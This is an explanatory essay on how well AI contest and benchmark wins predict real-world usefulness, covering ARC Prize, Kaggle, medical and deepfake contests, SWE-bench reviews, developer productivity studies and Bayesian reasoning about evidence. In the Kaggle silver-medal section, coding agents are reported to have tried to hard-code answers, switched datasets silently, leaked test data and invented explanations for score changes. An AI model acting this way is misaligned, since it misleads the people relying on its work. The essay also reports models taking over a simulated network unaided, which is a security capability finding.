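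ARC Prize also runs a contest on these games, in which entrants must work offline with open models. The team Tufa Labs led at the June milestone with a system that let a Qwen model write and run its own Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools worsened the results, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image. The third-placed entrant built a system to generate and compare several possible moves, but scored best with it switched off. Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56%. Its experience suggests that a better model helps more than clever tools, although memory still mattered to other entrants. The winners of the paper prize gave a model its complete history in a game and let it search that history with code.

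### 150 models for one Kaggle win

Teams can also improve accuracy by combining many models. In March 2026, the winner of a Kaggle contest on predicting which customers would leave a phone company used 150 models, chosen from 850 experiments. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes how the winner guided GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which together wrote over 600,000 lines of code.

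The method is called stacking. The entrant divides the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to make predictions for the part left out. The entrant repeats this with each part until every customer has a prediction. After doing the same with many models, the entrant trains a second-level model on their predictions to learn how much to rely on each one. The winning entry had four such levels.

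Combining models helps because their errors partly cancel out. If m models have equally large errors with correlation ρ between any two, the variance of the error of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

where σ² is the variance of one model's error. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by 4.6%. Averaging 150 reduces it by 5.1%. A stack can do better than a plain average by giving good models more weight, but the pattern of shrinking returns is similar. The last 140 models buy very little accuracy, which may still be enough to win a crowded contest, and a phone company would have to maintain all of them.

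The win is also weak evidence of what the language models could have done alone. The winner had them follow a procedure that experienced Kaggle competitors had already worked out, and people also contributed ideas. The agents mainly contributed speed, since they could write code for a new experiment as fast as the hardware could run the last one.

### From 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

The largest jump of the year came in the other ARC Prize contest, on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from the 2025 winning score of 24.03%. With 120 puzzles, the sampling error on Chen's score is only 2.6 points, so luck explains almost none of the rise.

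How Chen's system achieved this is less clear. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the score but not the method. Faisal attributes the year's ARC results in general to symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, and to adapting models during the test. ARC Prize states that entries ran without internet access, so Chen could not have passed the puzzles to GPT or Claude. The winners also had to publish their code, which lets other researchers measure what each part contributes.

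NVARC, the 2025 winner, trained a small language model on large numbers of artificial puzzles and then used test-time training, which trains the model further on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) tested this step separately in a system of this type. On 18 test grids from the public puzzles, the base model solved two without test-time training and three with it. On 30 artificial puzzles, test-time training raised the number solved from two to six. The second gain is probably not luck, but with so few puzzles its true size could be anywhere from 3 to 27 percentage points.

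Training on more artificial puzzles brought no large gain. A version trained on real puzzles and about 96,000 artificial ones scored 28.61% in a single run, about 3 points below the 31.7% average of another model in the study. One run is too few to tell whether the extra puzzles did harm.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver that uses explicit rules instead of a neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which is higher than 24.03% but about the same as the 31.7% that the NVARC-type model averaged without it.

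Better starting models could explain another part of the year's rise. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that Alibaba released in August 2026, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's own tests, which use no special software. But a contest entry with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Entrants could therefore beat the 2025 winner with either a better starting model or a very small one designed for the puzzles.

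### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet anticipated the difficulty of interpreting such wins. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it by supplying more training data or by building their own knowledge of the task into the program. With enough of either, a program can reach almost any score and still fail at everything else.

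He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The numerator is larger when a task differs more from what the system has already seen. If two systems reach the same score on the same new task, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

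Nemotron's olympiad result is the kind of win he had in mind. A student who read one worked solution every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would need 68 years to read Nano's 1.2 million. Many contestants at the informatics olympiad are under 18, and the best of them beat Nano with far less practice. The hand-built harness that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another is an example of knowledge that people built in.

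The usual reply is that general models now win too. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. These scores are all slightly higher than that of Chen's specialised system, but the general models were tested on a different set of puzzles and without its hardware limits. Systems built on general models have also won at AtCoder and learned the games of ARC-AGI-3. Preparation for one contest cannot explain good results in so many different contests.

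ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to what Chollet asked for, because its score depends on how many actions a player needs to learn a new game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls this a step change in "how efficiently it learns".

But the count starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training. For a leading language model, that includes much of the internet and, judging by Gemini's use of ARC's colour codes, probably a good deal of ARC material. In Chollet's formula, all of that belongs in the denominator. Training a model on that much text gives it a very large number of skills, but it can be broad without being efficient in his sense.

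For many purposes the difference doesn't matter. A customer, or an official who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, needs to know what the model can do, regardless of how its developer achieved it. The difference does matter for tasks that the training data do not cover, where the model has to learn on the spot. Private ARC-AGI-3 games have come closer to testing this than any other contest, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of general capability than a medal in programming. ARC Prize still does not consider it proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most other problems lack.

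## How contest winners do in practical work

A company that uses a winning model has to run it on new data every day, repair it when it breaks and deal with the consequences of its mistakes. Contests seldom score any of this. Earlier winners show how much these demands can matter, and by 2026 there was enough evidence to compare general AI systems in the same way.

### What Netflix did with its winner

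A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the Netflix Prize in 2009 by predicting film ratings 10.06% more accurately than the company's own program. A rival team had the same error to four decimal places but submitted 20 minutes later. Netflix paid the $1 million prize but never used the full winning system.

Amatriain and Basilico (2012), two Netflix engineers, explain in *Netflix Recommendations* that the team leading the Netflix Prize in 2007 had combined 107 methods after more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix adopted two of them. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network. A blend of the two had a typical error of 0.88 stars, compared with about 0.95 for Netflix's old program. This improvement of about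 7.5% was three-quarters of the improvement that won the prize two years later.

Netflix had to rework even these two methods. The team had built them for a fixed set of 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion and kept receiving more. The engineers also tried some of the later methods and decided the extra accuracy wasn't worth the work of installing them. By then Netflix was moving from posting DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people watched, so predicting star ratings mattered less.

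The Netflix Prize gave Netflix two useful methods, but the final gains in accuracy, which decided the winner, were the least useful in practice.

### Deepfakes from outside the contest

Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle in 2019 and 2020 to find programs that recognise videos with faked faces. It made the training videos with paid actors. For the final ranking, it used 10,000 videos that entrants had never seen, including real and fake videos from the internet.

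The company's summary, *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), gives a score of 82.56% for the best model on the public videos and 65.18% for the winner on the hidden ones. The second figure is probably the typical probability that the winner gave to the correct label, though many readers took it to be the share of videos the winner labelled correctly. The contest ranked models by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the correct label. The winner's log loss was 0.428, and e^(−0.428) is 0.652. On this scale, always answering "50%" scores 50%. The share of videos the winner labelled correctly may well have been higher than 65%.

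The drop is large on either interpretation, and the rankings changed too. The winner had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the other four prize winners had been 6th, 10th, 17th and 37th. Tuning to the public scores may have contributed, but unfamiliar videos are the more likely cause, because Kaggle contests with randomly split test sets rarely show a gap nearly this large.

Detectors also become less accurate as fakes improve. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) collected fakes that circulated in 2024 and tested open-source detectors on them. The detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, was 45% to 50% lower than on older benchmarks.

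### Medical winners at other hospitals

Winning medical programs have sometimes been about as accurate on new data as in the contest, but that doesn't establish that a clinic can rely on them. In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America held a contest on estimating children's bone age from X-rays of the hand, which doctors use to diagnose growth disorders. Beheshtian and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model Using Hand Radiographs*, tested the winning program on 1,202 X-rays from a separate collection. Its average error was 6.9 months, compared with 6.8 on the contest data. Yet they judged that 16% of its estimates on the new X-rays were wrong enough to affect a child's care.

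PANDA, a contest on grading prostate cancer, had a similar result. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten et al., 2022) reports how well the programs of 15 leading teams agreed with specialists, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.93 on the contest's data and 0.86 to 0.87 on slides from other American and European sources.

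The best program in a contest can also do far worse than the people who do the job. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter et al., 2020) reports the results of a contest on reading mammograms. When set to catch the same share of cancers as American radiologists, the top program correctly cleared 66.2% of women without cancer, while the radiologists cleared 90.5%. For every 1,000 women without cancer, the program would raise 338 false alarms and the radiologists 95.

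When Schaffter and colleagues combined the best programs with the radiologists' judgements, the false alarms fell to 80. Replacing a clinic's radiologists with the winner would have done great harm, but adding the programs as a second opinion might have helped a little. The leaderboard showed neither effect because it compared the programs only with each other, and not in combination with radiologists.

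### Damage maps that people still draw

After an earthquake or a storm, rescue services need to know which buildings have collapsed. The 2019 xView2 contest asked entrants to find damaged buildings in satellite images from the xBD dataset and grade the damage on a four-level scale. Seven years later, people still make most damage maps by eye, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. The work is slow and hard to scale up when several disasters happen at once.

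One reason is that programs still perform poorly on kinds of disaster and parts of the world that were not in their training data. Another is that the usual test supplies images that a rescue service may not have. The xBD data pair each image of a damaged place with one from before the disaster. In a real emergency there may be no earlier image, and the first satellite to pass over may carry radar instead of an ordinary camera. The paper therefore proposes redefining the task so that a program must work with whatever images arrive.

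Simpler versions of the task also leave out information that rescuers need. If a program only reports whether each patch of ground contains a damaged building, a "no" can mean either an intact house or an empty field. Adjusting the model won't fix this, because the task itself doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

General AI systems now compete on software tasks in much the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs described earlier, a fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it into the code.

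METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, compared the two standards by asking four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one, and they would have merged only 68% of the human fixes. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a rate of 34% would become 50%.

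Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the reported problem.

The score clearly overstated the models' practical ability, but the review did not measure what they could have achieved. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. The five models also date from 2024 and 2025. As of 22 November 2026, METR's *Notes* page listed no repeat of the review with newer models, so "half" is not a reliable figure for current systems.

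Automated tests may also reject a working solution that differs from the original fix because, as OpenAI points out, the tests in a pull request check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed some of the failed fixes for 27 bugs and found a valid fix for only one of those bugs.

### Whether a better score means more finished work

If a higher benchmark score reflects more useful ability, developers should get more done when they switch to a higher-scoring model. A US export control directive created a natural test of this on 12 June 2026, when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of the model's users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro.

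Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these developers on the code-sharing site GitHub before, during and after the ban, along with 8,908 others who never used Fable. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes the effect of anything that affected all developers on the same day. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable available (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the difference could easily be chance.

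The result is weaker than the title suggests. Before Fable's release these developers were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests, which left only 7.3 points to gain. The study can't rule out a true effect of 4.3 points, which would have eliminated more than half of the failures. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own work in 95% of the merged cases, so a merge mostly means that the developer was satisfied. Many developers also never went back to Fable. In the two weeks after the ban ended, only 27% of the group's pull requests named it.

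Hua's second comparison is less affected by this problem. It covers 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six releases, developers who switched increased their weekly merged pull requests by 2.4% relative to those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). The developers chose when to switch, and the comparison covers only the first week, but a large jump in output would still have been visible.

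A randomised pilot found a large effect on a different kind of task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable reached in about 4.4 hours the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

Both findings can be right. METR's participants had one hard task with a number they could always improve, much like a contest. The GitHub developers mostly gave their models work that older models could already do. Hua suggests this explanation and cites surveys in which engineers say they hand over tasks that are simple or easy to check. If so, a lead on a hard benchmark would predict little about routine work but a good deal about the hard problems that people haven't yet begun to delegate.

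The effect of using AI at all has also changed quickly. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025, when the best models could already fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A newer trial is hard to interpret because many developers now refuse to take part, since they would have to do some of their work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The people most likely to benefit are missing from the data, so the trial probably understates the speed-up.

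### Research work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on the work their staff hand to AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The October figure was 79% for monitoring training runs, which mostly means noticing when something goes wrong, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

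Three months earlier, an OpenAI system had beaten all the human finalists at AtCoder. That win was a poor guide to ordinary programming at OpenAI, where the success rate on serving code was only 25%. However, staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't describe research work as a whole. If researchers give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will also understate the progress.

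Whether a 46% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to recognise a failure. On a three-hour task, the agent saves an average of 0.46 × 3 ≈ 1.4 hours, minus the time someone spends checking its work. It is well worth trying the agent first if checking takes ten minutes, but the researcher would be quicker without it if checking takes two hours.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). A year earlier, the company's AI had reached gold-medal level at the world finals in university programming. The 88% figure may overstate the gap between contest results and practical work, because a person may step in out of habit, to follow company policy, or to say what the change is for. It does show that people were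 still part of the process a year after the contest result.

### From olympiad medals to research in mathematics

In mathematics, research success quickly followed contest success. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Many people doubted that a medal meant much for research, because Olympiad problems have known answers and short solutions, and clever school students can solve them in a few hours.

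In June 2026, a project called First Proof tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, so no model could have learned the answers. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and one each from academic groups at UCLA, Princeton and ETH Zurich. Experts in each field graded the proofs. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven of the ten right.

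News reports called this a defeat for AI, although no mathematician sat the test. Husain, in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, writes that no system matched a top mathematician and that the systems made factual errors even when told to check their references. The human score was perfect by construction, because the organisers chose problems that someone had already solved and each author answered only questions from their own work. Few mathematicians could have solved six of the ten, because the problems came from several fields. The test also left out some of the strongest systems of the time, including Google's Aletheia and Anthropic's full Claude Mythos.

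Four months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three manuscripts it withdrew shared a sign error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The lower rate doesn't show that the model is weaker than the best First Proof system, which scored 60% or 70%, because nobody knew in advance whether the model's problems were within reach.

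The 2025 olympiad gold medals overstated AI's research ability at first and understated it later. AI could not do research until about a year after winning them, but anyone who dismissed the olympiad as a school contest would have been badly surprised by October.

### Hacking contests and a simulated company network

In one security contest, the winner was a poor guide to how the two sides did overall. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, gave the same 36 challenges to human teams and to teams using AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one human team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. On average, though, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams were also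 three to four times as fast.

By the company's 2026 contest, people and AI had become hard to compare because the best teams used both. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an AI agent. This doesn't show that the agents caused their high rankings, since strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a test closer to a real attack, in which models have to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The conditions favoured the models, which faced no active defenders, had no safeguards and, because of a setup error, started with some extra access.

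OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on that network, even though OpenAI won at AtCoder with a model it described as comparable to GPT-5.6. People judging by that win would have expected too much of the model in this kind of work. The November 2025 hacking contest would have led them to expect too little of AI, since a result of 32 challenges out of 36 was no sign that AI would be taking over whole simulated networks 13 months later.

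### What contests leave unscored

Contest entrants receive a problem that somebody else has found and defined, but they still have much to do. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, the data scientist Lukyanenko describes a three-month contest on predicting the rock layers along a well, in which his team came 93rd out of more than 6,000. AI agents wrote essentially all of his code, while he decided what to try. One agent kept trying to write in the answers for the three wells it could see, although Kaggle replaces those wells with hidden ones for scoring. Agents also switched datasets without telling him, let test information leak into training, and made up reasons for changes in the score. The medal therefore reflects a person's work in dealing with these problems as well as the agents' coding.

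Work without a clear goal resembles a contest even less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where a computer can score the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

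Code maintenance is hard to study because most of the work comes after a study has ended. Hua looked for pull requests that developers reverted within 30 days, but there were too few after the model upgrades to compare. The data can't be used to identify bugs that developers fixed in other ways, or code that nobody on the project understands a year later.

Mistakes also do more harm at work. At the mathematical olympiad, a wrong proof scores no lower than a blank page. In a company, someone has to find the error and repair whatever depends on it. If a correct answer saves one hour and an undetected wrong one wastes three, an agent must be right on more than 75% of tasks to save time overall. Two systems with the same contest score can therefore differ greatly in value if one tends to flag uncertain answers.

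Many contests also count only an entrant's best attempt, while users need the system to work every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, tests this reliability with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The table shows how the top five of 18 models did under three scoring rules.

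| What counts as success | Top five models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four tries at a family | 100% |
| Every variant in a family right on all four tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest under the strictest rule, which requires a model to answer all four variants in a family of questions correctly on all four tries. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right for only 0.97^16 = 61% of families. Astra's score is much higher, so its errors must be concentrated in certain families, and it is dependable on the rest. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved looking at images. A company could therefore reduce its risk considerably by finding out which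 kinds of question a model gets wrong and giving those to people.

The sample also favors easy questions that models sometimes get wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. The leading models probably fail less often on everyday questions of the same difficulty than the table suggests. But even rare failures add up on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never detects its own mistakes, will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time.

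## How much a win should change one's beliefs

A company thinking of giving a job to a contest winner usually has some opinion of the system before it hears of the win. How far the win should move that opinion depends on how easily a system that can't do the job could have won anyway. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns this into a calculation:

odds after the win = odds before the win × P(win if the system can do the job) / P(win if it cannot)

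The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The two cases below use invented numbers. In both, the company starts by thinking there is a 20% chance the system can do the job, or odds of 1 to 4.

- The tasks resemble old ones that anyone can download. A system that can do the job would win 40% of the time, and one merely trained for the contest would win 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the company's belief rises to 33%.
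- The tasks are new and nobody has trained for them. A system that can do the job would win 45% of the time, and one that can't would win 5% of the time. The ratio is 9, the odds become 9 to 4, and belief rises to 69%.

The starting belief matters too. With a ratio of 9, a company that began at 50% would end at 90%, while one that began at 2% would end at about 16%.

Nobody measures these probabilities directly, so the results are only as accurate as the guesses. But the calculation shows which guesses matter. Suppose the company in the second case thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the system had seen the answers, and that seeing them would have guaranteed a win. The chance of a win without the ability rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the ratio falls to 3.5. The company should then end at 47% instead of 69%, which removes nearly half of the increase.

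### What makes a win stronger evidence

Anything that would help a system win without the ability lowers the likelihood ratio.

| Feature of the win | Higher ratio | Lower ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Tasks written after the system's training ended | Old tasks, or new ones much like them |
| Entries by the winner | One, fixed in advance | The best of many |
| Special training | None for this contest | Large amounts of practice on similar tasks |
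| Harness | The software that customers also get | Software built for the contest |
| Margin | Many standard errors | Within sampling error |
| Repeated wins | In contests of different kinds | In the same contest each year |
| Closeness to the work | Tasks and scoring taken from the job | Tasks chosen because they are easy to score |

A strong result can be weak evidence if it is the best of many entries. Suppose a system that can do the job reaches a high score in 90% of attempts, and one that can't reaches it in 10%. A single success is then nine times as likely to come from a capable system as from an incapable one, given equal numbers of each. If the team makes ten independent attempts and reports only the best, the capable system almost always reaches the score, and the incapable one reaches it 65% of the time. The ratio falls from 9 to about 1.5, so a 20% belief that the system can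 do the job should rise to only 28%. A larger field of rivals inflates the winning score through the winner's curse, but it also makes it harder for a weak system to come first.

A wide margin rules out luck as the explanation for a win, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. One model's score of 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game, achieved with a hand-built harness, was not luck, yet the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

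Repeated wins add up quickly if each is new evidence. Three wins with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8, almost as high as the ratio for one win on fresh tasks. However, a system that won last year because its makers trained it on that kind of puzzle will probably win this year for the same reason. The ratio for the second win therefore has to compare systems that have already won once, and it may be close to 1.

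### Why the contest winner is often not the best at work

Job performance is usually a matter of degree, not the yes-or-no question considered so far, and the company wants to know how good the winner will be. If contest scores and job performance both follow bell curves and have correlation r, a system that scores z standard deviations above average in the contest will, on average, perform r × z standard deviations above average at work.

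If a winner scores 3 standard deviations above the field's average in a contest that correlates 0.6 with the job (again an invented figure), its expected level at work is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation around that estimate is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so there is a 95% probability that the winner's level at work is between 0.2 and 3.4 standard deviations above average. Statisticians call the fall from 3 to 1.8 shrinkage. It happens because some of what separates contest entries doesn't matter at work, and the winner probably has an unusual amount of it.

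The expected lead shrinks further when the correlation is lower. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy at identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. At that correlation, if a model leads by 3 standard deviations on one task, its expected lead on the other is about 0.5.

After shrinkage, the contest winner still has the highest expected performance at work, but it can be unlikely to be the best. Suppose the winner finished 3 standard deviations above the field and ten rivals all finished 2 above. If the correlation between contest and work performance is 0.6, each rival has a 30% chance of doing better at work than the winner, and the winner has only about a 25% chance of beating all ten. Each rival has about a 7.5% chance of being the best, so the winner is the best single choice, but the company would do better to try several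 of the leaders on its own work.

A correlation between contest scores and performance on other work, measured on ordinary systems, can also overstate how well a system trained for the contest will do that work, because the training raises its contest score but may do little to improve its other work.

### Possible, best or generally able

People use wins to support at least three different claims, and the same win can have a very different likelihood ratio for each.

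A win is the strongest evidence that something can be done at all. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that some program can solve a certain kind of problem. Suppose also that an entrant has a 50% chance of solving it if it is solvable, and that if it isn't, there is a 1% chance that a leak or a scoring error will make it look solved. An apparent success is then 50 times as likely if the problem is solvable, so seeing one raises the 20% to 93%. The number of attempts and the amount spent on hardware matter to a customer, but they don't affect this conclusion as long as someone can check the answer.

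The claim that the winner is the best system needs much more evidence, because close rivals may be just as good. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict events in young people's lives, the organisers created new test sets by sampling the evaluation data with replacement. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that, for school grades, a model other than the winner came first in more than half of these sets.

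A single win can count against general ability. Specialised systems win many contests, so a win may suggest specialisation when an entry's makers have not revealed how they built it. If a specialised system would win 30% of the time and a general one 10%, the likelihood ratio for general ability is one third, and a 20% belief that the system is general should fall to 8%. Benchmark scores also share a common factor, meaning that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, and this counts in favour of general ability. But evidence for general ability mostly has to come from the same system doing well on many different tasks without new training for each.

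### What must hold before a score supports a claim

Bayes' rule gives evidence a weight, but it doesn't help identify the ways a system could win without the ability. Research on construct validity, which began with psychological and educational tests, is more useful for that. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. A test can therefore be valid for choosing between two network designs but not for deciding whether to use either in a hospital.

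Their procedure has four steps: state the intended conclusion precisely, list the conditions that would make it follow from the score, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They distinguish five kinds of condition.

| Validity | What has to hold | What the score then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The test items are numerous, drawn independently from one source, and had no influence on the model | About the same score on new items from that source |
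| External | Results hold on related data and under other scoring rules | Similar results on related benchmarks |
| Content | The problem, the data and the scoring rule represent the task | Performance on the task itself |
| Consequential | The scoring rule reflects the costs of mistakes, and the test conditions match those of use | Usefulness in a particular application |
| Auxiliary | The models are varied, the data set is large enough, and the data include everything relevant | The best score is close to the best possible one |

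Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates do not support claims about image classification in general, because error rates change too much from one data set to the next. ImageNet's content is also a problem, since 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds and about a fifth of its images have several plausible labels. Like Hardt, they accept only a narrower claim about how models rank on image classification.

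WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, does better on internal and content validity, but a win on it doesn't establish that a model will be useful in practice. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine learning model to beat a leading physical forecasting system on several of the benchmark's measures. An energy company might want to use GraphCast to plan its supply of solar power. Overestimating sunshine can leave a grid short of electricity, which is worse than the surplus left by underestimating it, but the benchmark's default measures don't reflect that difference. They also penalise missed storms too little. The company also needs to know how uncertain each forecast is, and GraphCast doesn't provide that information. Finally, the benchmark supplies data that physical models have cleaned, whereas live measurements may be noisy or incomplete.

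Claims about the abilities of language models need two further checks. A test of legal reasoning should correlate with other tests of legal reasoning (convergent validity) and not with tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). The second check is hard to pass because the common factor makes scores on different tests correlate.

Each failed condition means a model could get a high score without the ability, which is a reason to lower the likelihood ratio. The framework doesn't specify by how much. It counts both a contaminated test set and an odd choice of dog breeds as threats to validity, though contamination can account for a whole lead and the choice of breeds probably changes little.

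### Why losing can mean very little

If a win is evidence for an ability, a loss must be evidence against it, but often much weaker evidence. In the earlier contest with new tasks, a system with the ability lost 55% of the time, and one without it lost 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a loss is 0.55/0.95 = 0.58, which lowers belief that the system has the ability from 20% to 13%. If the organisers set the system up so badly that it would win only 10% of the time even with the ability, the ratio is 0.90/0.95 = 0.95, and belief falls only to 19%.

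A model's set-up can have a large effect on its score. In early 2026, Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, ran 65 forecasting bots that used the same instructions but mostly different language models. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort came first, scoring 11.3 points above the average competitor. The same model with its standard setting scored 4.6 and didn't make the top twelve. Metaculus tested eight models in both ways, and all eight did better with more reasoning. Someone who saw only the standard result would have thought GPT-5.1 was an ordinary model. The gaps between harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 were even larger.

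Even when every entrant fails, the task may be possible. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, and the best scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Some researchers wondered whether life events are unpredictable, but Freiesleben and Zezulka reject that conclusion because the conditions needed to support it were not met. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information about each. Other researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, and found causes that the survey had missed. One girl got better grades than the models predicted because people outside her immediate family gave her strong support. A model in another study, using different data, scored 0.53 when predicting people's hourly wages.

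### A test case: AI in forecasting tournaments

Metaculus also runs a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots predict the answers to about fifty questions, such as who will win an election. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup, the first time an AI had won, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports. A year earlier, an AI came eighth out of 549, the first to finish in the top ten, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

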